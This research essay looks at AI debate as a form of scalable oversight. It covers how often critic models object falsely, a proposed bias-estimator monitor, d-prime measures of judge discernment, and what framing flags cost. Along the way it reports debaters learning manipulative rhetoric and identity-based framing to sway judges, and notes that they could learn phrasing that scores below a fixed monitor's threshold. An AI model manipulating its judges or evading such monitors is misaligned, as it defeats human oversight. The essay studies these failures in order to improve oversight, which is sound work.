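In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how often critics object to correct answers before any debate training. One copy of a model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, read the solution and agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could win by agreeing with a good solution, and for programming problems its prompt included a warning that it would lose if it disagreed with a solution the judge accepted.

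The second column below gives false objections as a share of all debates, as published. The other two follow from the same published figures.

| Critic and task | False objections | Objections to answers that were wrong | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 0.8% | 97% of objections | 22% |
| Opus 4.6, puzzles | 1.7% | 92% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, code | 3.5% | 85% | 27% |
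| gpt-oss-120B, code | 3.0% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 10.7% | 67% | 37% |

If each objection gained 1 point when the answer was wrong and lost 3 when the answer was right, four of the five critics would have a net gain. The weakest would lose about 0.3 points per objection, unless it objected only when it was most confident. All five made more errors by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. Excessive agreement is therefore the more common error before training, so rewarding objections makes some sense.

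These figures slightly overstate how well the critics did, because a critic can correctly reject a solution for a bad reason. In one debate, the critic found an input on which a program failed, but misreported what the program would print. These critics had no training in debate. Results from the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained suggest that the rates could rise a lot once objections are rewarded.

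Elasky and colleagues think false objections are more common in code because they are easier to make plausible there. A critic can walk through a correct program, leave out one line, and reach a convincing but wrong result. In the puzzles, several worked examples usually expose a false rule. Framing flags are probably more like objections to code. Debater A could claim that "homemade" is a signal to rural conservatives, and no worked example would prove the claim wrong.

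A weak arbiter might also accept such a claim without checking it. When a critic was present, the gpt-oss-20B judge did its own checking in 16% to 31% of the correct verdicts reviewed, compared with 67% to 82% without one. It tended to summarise what the critic said instead. Another AI model classified this behaviour and no person checked its classifications, so the large drop is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Debate did not improve this judge's verdicts, but it helped in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge kept checking for itself.

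Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for objections that a judge can test, and letting critics agree when they find nothing wrong. Two parts of a framing flag are testable. A program can check that the quotation is accurate. This would have caught a critic that misread a 6 as a 7 in a solver's puzzle solution, then repeated the claim after the solver quoted the row. The arbiter can compare the original passage with the restatement and ask whether a careful judge would learn anything more from the original. The claim about which group the words appeal to remains a matter of opinion.

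### A third agent that marks risky claims

A developer could have a model with no stake in the outcome flag appeals to the judge's identity, instead of having debaters accuse each other. *Can We Trust the Judge?*, a LessWrong essay, proposes a "bias estimator" that reads both debaters' arguments and marks the smaller claims within them that are likely to exploit a judge's biases. The proposal addresses systematic human error, which AISI and Anthropic both treat as a weak point for debate, according to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*.

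The estimator would give each subclaim a risk score based on known biases, including framing effects, with weights taken from research on people. If a subclaim scored above a threshold, such as 0.7, the system would either withhold it from the judge or show it with a warning and ask her to reconsider. To make the test difficult, the essay proposes training one debater on a large collection of psychology experiments and letting it use persuasive techniques freely. The estimator would train on the same collection.

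The judge would rate whether each subclaim was true and how confident she was. The essay would use these ratings to calculate d′ ("d-prime"), a measure of how well she separates true subclaims from manipulative ones:

d′ = z(share of true subclaims accepted) − z(share of manipulative subclaims accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and the essay treats a d′ of 1 as moderate ability.

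Warnings could make a judge more suspicious of everything without making her better at telling true subclaims from manipulative ones. This measure would reveal that problem, which a count of rejected manipulations would miss. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of true subclaims and 40% of manipulative ones, so d′ is 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. If warnings lower those rates to 60% and 20%, she accepts half as many manipulative subclaims, but d′ is still 0.25 + 0.84, or about 1.1.

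The estimator has no incentive to favour either side, so in principle it is fairer than a debater, but it is less likely to keep up with the debaters as they train. If it stays fixed, they can learn which phrases score below 0.7, just as they can learn what gets past a neutral rewriter. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, using critics that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. The essay, which reports no results, proposes updating the estimator with feedback from the debates. That might help, but its author isn't sure that a model trained on psychology tasks can spot manipulation in free-flowing arguments at all.

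Withholding a whole subclaim also loses more information than a debater's flag does, because a flag has to restate the claim. If the estimator blocked B's sentence about the wriggling child, the judge would never learn about the tape. A developer could combine the two approaches by having the estimator propose flags in the same format for the arbiter to rule on.

### Whether noticing a bias protects the judge

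Flags might be unnecessary if the judge could learn to spot manipulation herself. The detective-story debates, in which Liu and colleagues found that rhetorical techniques shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, offer some evidence on this. After giving their verdicts, participants reported whether they had noticed biased arguing and from which side.

The judges' answers were barely better than guesses. Of the judges who read a debate containing one of the techniques, 55% reported noticing bias, but so did 49% of those who read a plain debate. Treating the second figure as a false alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.17. Only 30% of the judges who read a manipulated debate correctly named the side using the technique.

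The 88 judges who correctly named the side using the techniques had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else (p = 0.014). Since each side used the techniques about equally often, a judge who ignored them would choose the side using them about half the time. So noticing the techniques may have removed their whole effect. But judges answered the questions after giving their verdicts, and a judge who had just rejected one side's case had a reason to call that side biased. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

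Judges who named the right side were also no more accurate, at 52% compared with 51%. The techniques supported the true accusation as often as the false one, so discounting them helped in some debates and hurt in others. A flag can remove an unfair advantage without showing which answer is true.

Judges' written explanations of their verdicts give even weaker evidence. Eight of the 13 judges who mentioned a bias (62%) sided with the debater using the technique, compared with 104 of the 162 who mentioned neither a bias nor a flaw in the reasoning (64%). With only 13 people, the first figure has a margin of error of about 26 points either way, and some of them may have meant their own biases. Another 19 judges pointed to a flaw in the reasoning, and nine of them (47%) sided with that debater. If anything, this hints that explaining what is wrong with an argument works better than calling it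 biased, but the numbers are far too small to rely on.

Developers could also warn judges before a debate. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek and colleagues found that short videos about common manipulation techniques, including emotional language and scapegoating, made people better at recognising them. A developer could show similar videos to every judge without accusing either debater. But recognising a technique may not be enough to resist it. In the detective-story study, participants who said they were familiar with a technique were just as likely to side with the debater using it as those who weren't. They hadn't been trained, though, so this is only weak evidence against the videos.

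A could also answer B's appeal with its own, such as "families like ours deserve masks that work". Chong and Druckman's *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007) tested competing frames on two political issues and found that competition changes the influence of framing without eliminating it. A frame's quality mattered more than how often people encountered it. Counter-framing therefore helps A only if A can find an equally strong appeal, and A's ability to find one depends little on whether cloth masks block aerosols. Counter-framing also gives both debaters a reason to use more framing, whereas an upheld flag removes some of it.

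### What flags cost

Flags take up space that debaters could use for evidence. The sample flag about the wriggling child has 55 words, more than a third of the 150-word limit that constrained the mathematics critic. The developer could give each debater a separate allowance of one or two flags, which only the arbiter would read. This would save the judge's time but still take up the arbiter's.

Letting the accused debater reply would require an extra turn. When Kenton and colleagues let their solver answer the critic, with a weakened judge it learned to use bold type, capitals and accusatory language about the critic, though the extra turn also kept that judge reliable for longer. In the pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not they saw anything after the critic's opening statement. These debates were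 about whether answers were correct, but they suggest starting with one flag, one ruling and no reply.

False accusations can also discourage debaters from presenting useful evidence. Suppose B claims that a surgical-mask manufacturer paid for the laboratory test. As before, the claim is worth 0.16 points to B, and the arbiter would wrongly uphold a flag against it 30% of the time, in which case B would lose 1 point. If rejected flags carry no penalty, A will always flag the claim. B can then expect to lose 0.3 points and gain only 0.7 × 0.16, or about 0.11, so B will stop mentioning the funding. If A loses 3 points for a rejected flag, A can expect to lose points by flagging the claim and won't do it, so the judge still hears about the funding.

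Another problem with flags that the judge can see is that they draw attention to the identity cue. A judge who had read past "our families" sees it again in the flag, along with an explanation of which group it is meant to attract. She may then start to think of the mask question as one that divides parents from experts. Showing flags only to the debaters and the arbiter avoids this during training. Someone who reads a debate without an arbiter would have to see the flags herself, so those flags should point out only which words add no evidence, without naming the group.
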